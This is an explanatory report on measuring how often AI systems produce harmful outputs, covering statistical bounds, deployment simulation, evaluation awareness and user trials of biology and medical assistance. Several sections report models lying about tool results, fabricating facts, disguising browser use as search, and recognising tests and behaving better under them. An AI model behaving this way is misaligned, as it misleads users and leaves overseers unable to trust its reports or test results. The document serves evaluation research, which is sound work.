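The rate of sexual content was about 60 times as high in the test as in use, and the rate of graphic violence was more than 1,200 times as high, so a team can't estimate prevalence by dividing every test result by the same number. Sexual content was the most common of the five harms in use but only the third most common in the test. Help with non-violent crime never appeared in the test but appeared in about 11 of every 100,000 replies to users.

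### Intervals and the rule of three

A random sample of real questions avoids the bias of prompts chosen to cause trouble, but the result still varies by chance. If a harmful output appears in a share *p* of *n* independent tests, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate is:

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

Suppose 20 of 1,000 replies give an unsafe time. The estimated rate is 2 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.1 to 2.9 percent. If the team repeated the test many times, about 95 percent of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

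The usual formula works badly when there are few failures. For 2 failures in 100 tests, it gives an interval from −0.7 to 4.7 percent, although a rate can't be negative. The Wilson interval, a common alternative for small counts, runs from about 0.6 to 7.0 percent. For no failures, the usual formula gives 0 ± 0, which wrongly implies certainty that the harm never occurs.

A clean result does put a limit on the rate. The upper bound is the rate *r* at which the chance of no failures in *n* independent tests, (1 − *r*)ⁿ, falls to 5 percent:

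(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *r*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small rates, ln(1 − *r*) is close to −*r*, so:

***r* ≈ 3 / *n***

If 3,000 tests produce no failures, the rule of three gives a 95 percent upper confidence bound of about 0.1 percent on the failure rate. A rate that high would mean 1,000 harmful outputs in a million conversations.

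| Tests, all without failures | Upper bound on the rate | Cases this allows in a million conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

The true rate may be well below the bound, or even zero. The bound only excludes rates that would have produced at least one failure in 95 percent of such tests. It doesn't mean the true rate has a 95 percent probability of being below the bound, because that probability also depends on what the team knew beforehand.

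A harm that occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in 1,000 tests, because 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095. About nine in ten teams that ran 1,000 tests would therefore miss it, though it would occur about 100 times in a million conversations.

Recognising an unfamiliar kind of failure may take more than one example. Williams and colleagues assumed that their search would reliably notice a new kind of misbehaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. With about 700,000 conversations, the lowest rate they could rule out was about 0.003 percent, which corresponds to 20 expected cases. The rule of three would have given a limit of 0.0004 percent.

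All these bounds apply only to inputs like the tested ones, and they assume that the judge catches every failure.

### Near-duplicate prompts

The rule of three also assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose the 3,000 prompts came from 30 handwritten questions, each of which a language model reworded 100 times. If the assistant handles one version of a question safely, it will probably handle most of the others safely too, so the later versions add less evidence than the first.

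Survey statisticians have a formula for this. If each original has *m* versions and the results within such a group have a correlation of *ρ*, the effective number of tests is roughly:

effective *n* = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

If the results for different versions of a question are uncorrelated, the 3,000 prompts count as 3,000 tests and the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1 percent. With a correlation of 0.1, they count as about 275 tests and the bound rises to about 1.1 percent. If all versions of a question always give the same result, there are only 30 independent tests and the bound is about 10 percent.

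The team can't estimate the correlation from a test without failures, because every result is the same. It could use the correlation from an earlier test that did have failures, or at least report the number of handwritten questions alongside the total. If the team repeats a single question 3,000 times, the bound of 0.1 percent applies only to that question.

### Extrapolating rare behaviour from a small sample

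A query that hasn't yet produced a harmful reply may still have some chance of producing one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these chances to estimate the risk in a large number of queries from a much smaller test. It measures each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one reply to it shows the harmful behaviour. A tester can estimate this by sampling many replies. For one specific harmful sentence, a program can instead calculate the probability from the model's probabilities for each token, which takes much less computation.

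Most of the danger often comes from a few queries with unusually high elicitation probabilities. As people send more queries, the highest elicitation probability among them is likely to rise. Jones and colleagues found that this rise often follows a regular pattern. If we write the highest probability as 10⁻ᵏ, so that *k* is 6 for one in a million, then *k* shrinks by about the same proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

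In an invented example, the worst query in 100 has a one in a million probability of producing the harmful output (*k* = 6), and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000 (*k* = 4). If *k* keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, the worst in 10,000 will have a probability of 0.2 percent (*k* of about 2.7), and the worst in 100,000 will have a probability of 1.7 percent (*k* of about 1.8). The team would then expect the worst of 100,000 queries to produce the harmful output about once in 60 tries, although it has tested only 1,000 queries and may never have seen that output.

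The actual method uses more than two points. It converts each elicitation probability *p* into a score *ψ* = −log(−log *p*), takes the ten highest scores, and fits a straight line:

log(1 / *n*) = *a* × *ψ* + *b*

Here 1/*n* is the share of queries that score at least *ψ*, and *a* and *b* are constants. Extending the line gives the score that only one query in 100,000 should reach. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima, justifies this by showing that the upper tails of many distributions take this form.

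Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 queries. They used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been far off. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores instead of the top ten, had an average error of a factor of about 250 and was too low 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the new method. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

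The researchers also estimated the chance of at least one harmful reply across all queries. That chance can be high even if no single query is likely to produce one. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one is about 63 percent.

The method assumes that queries in the test and in use come from the same distribution. Attackers who adapt to the model's refusals, or users who find a new purpose for the product, would break this assumption. The forecasts also depend on only ten queries, so a different test sample could change them. The researchers checked extrapolations of up to about a thousandfold, whereas a popular model may answer billions of queries a day. They think the line would extend further, but checking this would require a far larger test.

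*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses another approach, importance sampling. The researchers alter a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that produces harmful replies more often. They sample from this version and weight each reply by how much less likely the original model is to write it. If 20 percent of the unsafe version's replies are harmful and the original is on average a ten-thousandth as likely to write them, the estimated rate is 0.002 percent. This takes fewer samples than waiting for the original model to fail, but it estimates the risk only for a given input, so a team still has to know which inputs users will send.

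### Simulating a deployment

Past conversations are the obvious source of realistic inputs, but an unreleased model hasn't had any. OpenAI's solution is deployment simulation, in which the new model writes replies to conversations that users had with an older one. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
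2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't on the list.
4. Fix the judge's instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, old or new, and count how often it appears. This rate is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same judge to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. The conversations were with the Thinking versions of four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, which reason in text before replying. The judge, another version of GPT-5, looked for 20 categories of output. Eleven were prohibited or sensitive content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results.

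OpenAI studied its own models, and its data cover only part of their use. The researchers included only users who let the company use their conversations to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, employees' chats, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, the coding product Codex and conversations with attached files. The results therefore don't directly apply to a kitchen assistant that another company builds through the API, or to a user who uploads a photo of a label.

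### How accurate were the forecasts?

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the best evidence, because the researchers registered them publicly before looking at the outcomes. They filed a first version before the model's release in March 2026. After the release, they improved the simulation and filed the final forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. They ran the simulation for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively.

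In one test, the researchers compared how well the simulation and the challenging prompts, which cover nine categories of prohibited content, predicted whether a harmful output would become more or less common. Over three launches, the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them and the challenging prompts in 7. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremism. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so they could not show a change. When the researchers also counted smaller changes, the gap narrowed to 20 of 27 cases for the simulation against 16 of 27 for the challenging prompts.

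Predicting the actual rates is harder. Across 60 forecasts from the three launches, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it looks, because some categories are hundreds of times as common as others, and a forecast could correlate well simply by putting the common categories high and the rare ones low. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5, so for a real rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7.

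A selection of the GPT-5.4 forecasts shows how much the quality varied. The rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Previous model, in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, in use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
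| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted a threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while appearing to search the web. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast. For calculator hacking and fabricated facts, assuming no change from the previous model would have been more accurate.

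The researchers had predicted that the simulation would beat this "no change" assumption overall, but the data did not support that prediction. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). It was closer to the real rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. This pattern is encouraging because developers most need to know about large changes, but they don't know before release which categories will change. OpenAI acknowledges that even occasional large errors make it hard to tell whether a predicted jump is real or an artefact of the simulation.

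The simulation did better against rates the researchers estimated from the challenging prompts, outperforming them in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). However, the researchers had corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes, and they say the result shouldn't count as confirmation.

The same judge assessed the simulated and the real replies, so a consistent judging error would affect both rates and the forecast would still look accurate. The comparison therefore shows how well the simulation predicts the judge's verdicts, but not whether exactly 39 of every 100,000 replies were hateful.

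### Why some forecasts missed

Williams and colleagues separated two sources of error. The first is the simulated environment, where the new model may run with different software or tools than in the real product. The second is the choice of conversations, because people may ask the new model things that those conversations don't include.

To measure the effect of the environment, the researchers had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own real conversations after release. Because these conversations came from the model's actual use, any difference from the real rate had to come from the environment. To measure the effect of the choice of conversations, they compared these results with GPT-5.4's replies to conversations from GPT-5.2. The environment was the same in both tests, so the difference came from the conversations.

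Differences between the test environment and the real one caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that the main cause was software that produced replies differently from the live product, and have since fixed the software. But the two kinds of error can cancel each other out, so fixing one could make some forecasts worse.

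Tools are harder to reproduce. If the kitchen assistant orders groceries, the simulation must not place real orders, and the shop's stock will have changed since the original conversation. OpenAI tried a solution on about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees, using a second language model to simulate the tools' responses. A third model then had to distinguish real sessions from simulated ones. At first it mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6 percent of the time. This rate rose to 49.5 percent, about what guessing would give, when the model simulating the tools had access to the original session, the code files, past tool responses and read-only versions of online services.

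The choice of conversations still matters, although it caused smaller errors here. In the typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Updates to the system prompt may explain part of this variation. The researchers conclude that using only the most recent conversations might improve the forecasts. Users may also ask a much more capable new model for things that no old conversation contains.

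The rule of three also applies to simulation. According to OpenAI, simulation in these experiments couldn't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. OpenAI therefore presents simulation as an addition to red teaming, which can look for such failures directly.

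### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside testers and new companies have no archive of private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether they could use WildChat instead. This public collection holds a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, whose users agreed to share them in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. The researchers took about 100,000 of them, had five OpenAI models write new final replies, and compared the rates of misbehaviour in those replies with the rates in real use.

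The forecasts were rough but informative. For the three most recent models, they were within a factor of about three on average, and across all five models their correlation with the real rates was 0.65. In their own analysis, Williams and colleagues found an average error of 2.4-fold for forecasts from WildChat and 1.75-fold for those from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a category 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

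It worked much worse for misbehaviour related to tools and long tasks. For six such categories, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. WildChat conversations are mostly short. About two-thirds of the sample contain no more than two user messages, and 3 percent consist only of a greeting. A kitchen team could use the cooking questions in WildChat to make a first estimate for its recipe advice, but it would learn little from them about an assistant that orders groceries.

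The method also needs a way to check the public data against real use. OpenAI could do this because it has both kinds of data. An outside tester who finds a rate of 20 in 100,000 on WildChat can't tell whether that is an accurate forecast of the rate in real use.

### Evaluation awareness

Harm can occur at a different rate in tests than in use, even when the requests cover the same subjects, because a model may detect that it is being tested. This is called evaluation awareness. The model might then behave better than usual, or worse if it infers that its actions have no real consequences.

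Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in three ways. They asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own conversations and tasks as real use or a test. They also had a monitor check the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and, separately, for any reasoning about how someone might oversee or score it.

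| Source of the inputs | Classified as a test | Stated that it was in an alignment test | Reasoned about oversight or scoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |

The model also recognised tests of ordinary ability almost every time. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". Some of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

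In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found that models from several companies can also tell tests from real use, though far from perfectly. They gave 12 models 746 records, some from tests and some from real use, and asked whether each came from a test. Given one record of each kind, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, would rate the test as more test-like about 89 percent of the time. The weakest would do so 76 percent of the time, and guessing would give 50 percent. Each company's newest model did better than its older ones. GPT-5.2's near-perfect score in OpenAI's experiment may partly reflect how artificial the chosen tests looked.

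Li and colleagues also found that models rated conversations as more or less test-like depending on which model had written the replies, which complicates deployment simulation. Regenerating up to nine of the last messages with another model didn't remove this effect. In a real forecast, the new model reads earlier replies by the old one, which may give it a clue that it is being tested. OpenAI's test of evaluation awareness couldn't detect such a clue, because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations in which it had also written the earlier replies.

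A model that can recognise a test when asked doesn't necessarily think about being tested unprompted, or behave differently because of it. Developers often look for explicit statements in the model's reasoning, but this method can miss awareness that the model doesn't express. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that Beam mentioned being tested about as often on most of the developer's safety tests as on prompts from real use, but cautions that the model may have been aware without saying so. Beam mentioned being tested more often when the tests included attempts to bypass its safeguards, and the developer thinks that recognising such an attempt may help the model resist it.

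Researchers can get stronger evidence of how awareness of being tested affects behaviour by changing that awareness directly. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes such an experiment from Claude Sonnet 4.5's system card. The experimenters suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned being tested less often and misbehaved more, which suggests that the ordinary test had made it look safer than it was. In several open models, though, adding or removing remarks about being tested has mostly changed the answers very little.

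If a model behaves better under test than in use, the rule of three bounds only its failure rate under test. The kitchen team might run 3,000 neatly formatted questions without a failure and conclude that unsafe times appear in at most 0.1 percent of replies, even though the rate for real cooks is higher. Another 30,000 questions in the same format would lower the bound without correcting the error. The team would learn more from a smaller set of real messages from cooks, with the typing errors and unfinished sentences left in.

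## Does a harmful output lead to harm to people?

The kitchen team estimates that 640 in a million conversations contain a reply with an unsafe cooking time. To show that those replies harm people, the team also has to know what cooks do with them.

### The steps from output to harm

For an unsafe cooking time to make someone ill, a cook has to receive it, believe it and act on it, and nothing must stop the effect. With invented figures, the 640 replies might shrink like this:

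| Step | Share that continues | Cases left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A cook receives an unsafe time | – | 640 |
| The cook makes the dish | 1 in 2 | 320 |
| The cook trusts the time and doesn't check the meat | 1 in 4 | 80 |
| The chicken carries enough bacteria to make someone ill | 1 in 10 | 8 |

If a new version sounds more confident and three in four cooks skip the check, the number of illnesses rises from 8 to 24, although the rate of unsafe replies hasn't changed. The assistant may not have caused all of the illnesses. If three of the original eight cooks would have undercooked the chicken with a recipe from elsewhere, the assistant caused five of those eight illnesses.

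Some outputs lead to harm in fewer steps than others. An insult can hurt as soon as someone reads it, and an agent that deletes a company's files does damage without anyone having to believe what it says. A poison recipe harms someone only if the user obtains the ingredients, follows the instructions and reaches a victim.

Output tests can overstate a harm when few people act on the output. They can also understate it when people can't follow safe advice correctly. For example, if an assistant says to cook chicken to 74°C, a judge will mark the reply as safe, but a cook without a thermometer may guess the temperature and undercook the chicken.

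A randomised controlled trial can measure the effect on people directly. Researchers randomly assign participants to use the system or do without it, then compare the results. AI safety researchers usually call the difference "uplift", meaning an increase in what people can do because they have access to AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the term as a main label because it implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.

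### Novices in a biology laboratory

AI companies and governments often list the risk that a model will help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Models do well on written biology tests, but making a weapon also requires laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models help novices with that work.

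The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group could use the internet but no AI tools. The other could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

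The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Of the 77 participants who had the models, 4 (5.2 percent) succeeded, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6 percent) who had only the internet. The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from the models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by more than two and a half.

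Because so few people finished, the researchers also pooled all five tasks in one analysis. They estimated that access to a model makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. If their statistical assumptions are right, the true value has a 95 percent probability of lying between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95 percent credible interval). That range includes 1, which would mean no effect. More participants with models than without them reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

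The trial doesn't rule out the listed harm, partly because it was too small for such difficult tasks. The researchers planned for success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. At the rate they saw without models, a trial of this size had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

The trial doesn't confirm the harm either, because the tasks were harmless substitutes for making a weapon. In some ways their task was easier than a real attacker's, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and never had to combine the steps into one project. But they had only eight weeks and couldn't study at home or ask an expert, so it's hard to say whether the trial overstates or understates what a determined person could do.

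The result is least informative about newer models. Participants often got stuck on molecular cloning because the models gave them incorrect genetic sequences and reagents, and a better model might not make those mistakes. Other obstacles may remain even as models improve. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching someone. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

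On computer-based biology tasks, models from the same period made a much larger difference. In a study of 57 novices, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests that experts had also taken, the novices with models outscored the experts, who had no AI help and at most 30 minutes per question. The two studies differ too much to compare directly, but together they suggest that models helped novices more with knowledge and planning than with bench work. A team with this harm on its list could record the evidence for each step separately.

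Researchers disagree about whether such trials should aim for a yes-or-no answer. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a pilot of a laboratory protocol with volunteers. It concludes that statistical power and formal hypothesis tests don't make sense for uplift studies, and that researchers should aim for a rich description of how AI changes what people do. Hong and colleagues' record of intermediate steps supports part of this argument, since counting only those who finished would have hidden the participants' progress. But without a comparison group, even a rich description can't show whether people got further because of the model.

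### Members of the public with a medical problem

The worry with medical advice is that people will fail despite a model's help, not that they will succeed with it, as in the laboratory trial. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults short descriptions of a medical problem, such as a sudden severe headache, and told them to imagine it was their own. Participants had to choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Doctors had agreed on the right answers in advance.

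The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. They also gave the full descriptions directly to the models. The table shows one measure, whether the answer included at least one relevant condition.

| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
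| Model alone, given the full description | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, at some point in a conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

The first drop came from what people told the models. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message left out important information. Participants added more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. People without medical training may not know which symptoms matter, so doctors ask about them.

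The second drop came from what people did with the replies. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34 percent were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7 percent were correct, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking out the right ones.

An output test would miss much of this. The models nearly always named a relevant condition when given the full description. Even a judge who read the real conversations would see many sensible replies to incomplete messages, and wouldn't know what the user had left out. Some replies were bad, though. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A tester could find that fault by repeating and rewording the input.

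Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted the results. The models usually passed medical exam questions on the same conditions, but in several cases a model scored above 80 percent on the questions while the people using it scored below 20 percent. The researchers then replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, far more often than real people did, and their scores were unrelated to real people's scores on the same problems. Their choices also varied too little. In 26 of 30 cases, they chose the right course of action in either all ten repeats or none.

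Whether the models harmed anyone is less clear. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with participants who used the models. But the choice of what to do probably matters more for a patient's health, and the groups didn't differ significantly on that. On average, only 43 percent of participants chose correctly. The trial shows that the models failed to help people decide what to do about this set of problems, but not that they led people to worse care than a web search would have.

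Nobody in the study was ill, and someone in real pain might describe their symptoms better, or might panic and describe them worse. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The researchers expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but say it is unclear whether real users will benefit.

In Zhang and colleagues' biology study, too, models working alone often did better than the novices who used them. Because of this gap, output tests overstate the benefit of medical advice and may overstate the danger of help with weapons. If people get better at using models, the gap could narrow in both areas, and a product could become more useful and more dangerous without any change to its outputs.

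### NIST's three levels of testing

NIST's programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) combines output tests with observations of users. The *ARIA Program Companion Document* sets out three levels of testing: model testing checks the abilities that developers claim, red teaming tries to induce failures, and field testing looks for good and bad effects in ordinary use. According to NIST, field testing can show what content people encounter, whether it affects them, how often, and which people it affects.

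Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe the pilot, for which five organisations submitted seven applications. Its three scenarios were mostly harmless stand-ins. In one, the application had to discuss a television series without revealing the plot, which represented protecting private or dangerous information. In another, it had to plan travel without inventing facts. In the third, it had to plan meals that met users' dietary needs, much like our kitchen assistant.

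The appendices to the pilot's report (NIST, 2025) show how the levels of testing differed for the meal planner. Model testing used eight fixed prompts about hamburgers and hot dogs, including one from a user with a nut allergy and one from a user who wanted them "the more raw, the better". Red teamers tried to get recipes with prohibited ingredients, or to make the planner withhold food advice it should have given. Field testers planned a meal for their own needs, then answered questions about whether the planner had ignored their restrictions and how likely they were to cook the meal. Their answers give some information about the later steps between output and harm.

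Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) report in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* that 457 people enrolled in the red-teaming event. But the scores that Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) analyse in *Branching Out* are based on only 196 annotated sessions and questionnaires from 51 red teamers and 19 field testers. The scores run from 0 to 10, and higher scores mean a greater risk that the application isn't valid and reliable.

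| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The travel planner and the television guide looked safest in model testing. The meal planner looked much worse in model testing than with real users. Greenberg and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for this difference. Users may have missed faults that the expert annotators noticed, the meal planner may handle isolated automated prompts badly, or the prompts may not resemble what people ask.

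The detailed scores suggest that the first reason isn't the full explanation. Annotators also rated the field testers' conversations, using five of the questions from model testing. On four of them, including whether the planner had broken its rules, they gave the field conversations a lower risk score, so the conversations themselves seem to have gone better. With only eight prompts and few testers, the difference could also be due to chance, and the researchers don't use the scores to rank the applications.

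The pilot shows that the choice of test can change which application looks risky, but it provides little evidence about harm because nobody checked whether the field testers cooked the meals or had a reaction to them. *Reality Check* (2025) argues that field tests are hard for developers to game because nobody can anticipate what thousands of testers will ask. The pilot's nineteen testers were too few to provide that protection. NIST has continued the work and published a planning manual for evaluations of this kind in September 2026.

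### What a user trial costs

User trials differ from output tests in more than price.

| | Output test | User trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost | Computing time, plus people to write inputs and check judgements | About £2,900 in payments to participants for Bean and colleagues; about 22,600 hours of participants' time for Hong and colleagues |
| Delay | Often hours or days for a rerun | About eight weeks of data collection in both trials, plus design, ethical review and analysis |
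| Ethics | Testers may have to read distressing content | Participants must consent, and researchers must protect them from serious harm |
| Realism | Real outputs, but no decisions by users | Real decisions, usually about an artificial problem |

The cost of a trial depends mostly on the task. An online trial with short written problems can be cheap enough for a small company to run, while a trial of laboratory work needs equipment, supervision and months of people's time.

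Delay is a problem for both kinds of trial because models change quickly. Two new models came out during Hong and colleagues' eight-week trial, and the researchers gave participants access to them partway through. By the time the results appeared six months later, developers had released newer models. A team can rerun an output test on every new version, but it will probably have to reserve user trials for major changes.

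A trial with people can also have sources of error that an output test doesn't. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, warns that participants in the control group may use AI at home, meet AI-written text in search results, or hear about the task from someone in the other group. Participants may also put in less effort than a motivated attacker. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the study's devices and network, yet 4 of the 76 people in the internet group still reported using AI occasionally. Excluding those 4 people didn't change the conclusions.

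### When a trial is impossible

Researchers can't ethically test some harms in a trial. For example, they can't give replies they expect to be dangerous to people at risk of suicide, or let a chatbot defraud people who haven't agreed to take part. For other harms, a trial would be ethical but impractical.

Detecting an increase in a rare harm takes a very large number of participants. If one in 10,000 chicken dinners causes food poisoning and the kitchen assistant doubles that rate, the team would need about 235,000 dinners in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase. The team would also knowingly be letting people eat unsafe food.

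The team could measure an earlier step instead. It could invite cooks to a test kitchen, randomly give half of them the assistant, and take the temperature of the chicken before throwing it away. If 10 percent of the control group and 20 percent of the assistant's users undercook the meat, about 200 cooks in each group would be enough to detect the difference. The trial would be safe and affordable. The team could then use food-safety data to estimate how many illnesses the undercooked meals would have caused. But people may cook more carefully when someone is watching, so the rates at home could be higher.

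Other harms need different stand-ins, each of which leaves something out.

| Harm | What can stand in for a trial | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An attack with a biological weapon | Harmless laboratory tasks | Getting materials, avoiding detection, carrying out the attack |
| Suicide after a conversation with a chatbot | Clinicians' ratings of replies, and studies of real cases | What would have happened without the chatbot |
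| Fraud | Simulated scams on volunteers who have consented | Real money, and victims who don't expect a test |
| Loss of public trust in news | Comparisons between places or periods with more and less AI use | Everything else that differed between them |

Harms that develop slowly, such as emotional reliance on a chatbot, are also hard to study in a trial, because the product may change before the trial ends. A developer may learn more about these harms by following real users after release, although people who choose to use a chatbot heavily may differ in other ways from those who don't.

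Bean and colleagues suggest running such tests in order. For example, researchers could first test whether a medical chatbot helps people with written problems, and move to increasingly realistic conditions only if it does. If it fails, they learn that it isn't ready without exposing patients to it.

Where no suitable stand-in exists, teams often rely on expert judgement, which can also be wrong. In a companion study to the laboratory trial, experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12 percent of participants would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 27 percent with models. The actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 percent. They overestimated both how easy the work was and how much the models would help.

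## Why does testing turn up harms that were not on the list?

The kitchen team's testers found the kidney beans even though nobody had listed natural toxins as a risk. A team writes its first risk list from what its members already know, such as past incidents, other organisations' lists and their own guesses about how people will use the product. The system can behave in ways that none of these cover.

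### Lists that come from earlier lists

According to OpenAI, developers generally build safety tests to look for specific misbehaviour, and tend to choose situations where it has occurred before. These tests are good at showing whether an old fault has returned, but they reveal little about faults nobody has seen yet.

Reusing public datasets carries the same limits from one project to the next. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse prompt datasets for red teaming. Ten of them reused existing datasets and often adopted their definitions of harm. One participant selected prompts with OpenAI's Moderation tool, then kept only those that drew replies Meta's Llama Guard labelled harmful. A dataset built this way would leave out any harm that either program fails to recognise.

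Participants' own choices also narrowed the search. One chose mostly prompts about illegal acts because he considered fake news about celebrities less severe. Another, who was building a dataset about stigma, kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to his team and to people living in the US. A third considered a dataset representative because it covered every category in a published taxonomy, but this coverage shows only that the dataset matches the taxonomy. If a taxonomy of food risks omits natural toxins, the kitchen team could cover every category without asking about beans.

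Among participants who collected real conversations, one defined 22 categories before seeing the material, and another grouped the conversations into six types afterwards. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues point out that fixed categories can miss unexpected harms, and that grouping afterwards can catch them but depends more on the researcher's judgement.

All 22 participants had a background in computer science. Fifteen were PhD students and only three worked in industry, so the interviews are better evidence about public datasets than about companies' internal lists. None of the participants had worked with experts outside computer science on red teaming, so no food scientist, for example, could have pointed out a missing category.

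### Questions and purposes that nobody foresaw

Even a good list of harms can't cover every input. With a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, there are 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, possible strings of twenty words. Most are nonsense, but there are still far more sensible ones than anyone could test.

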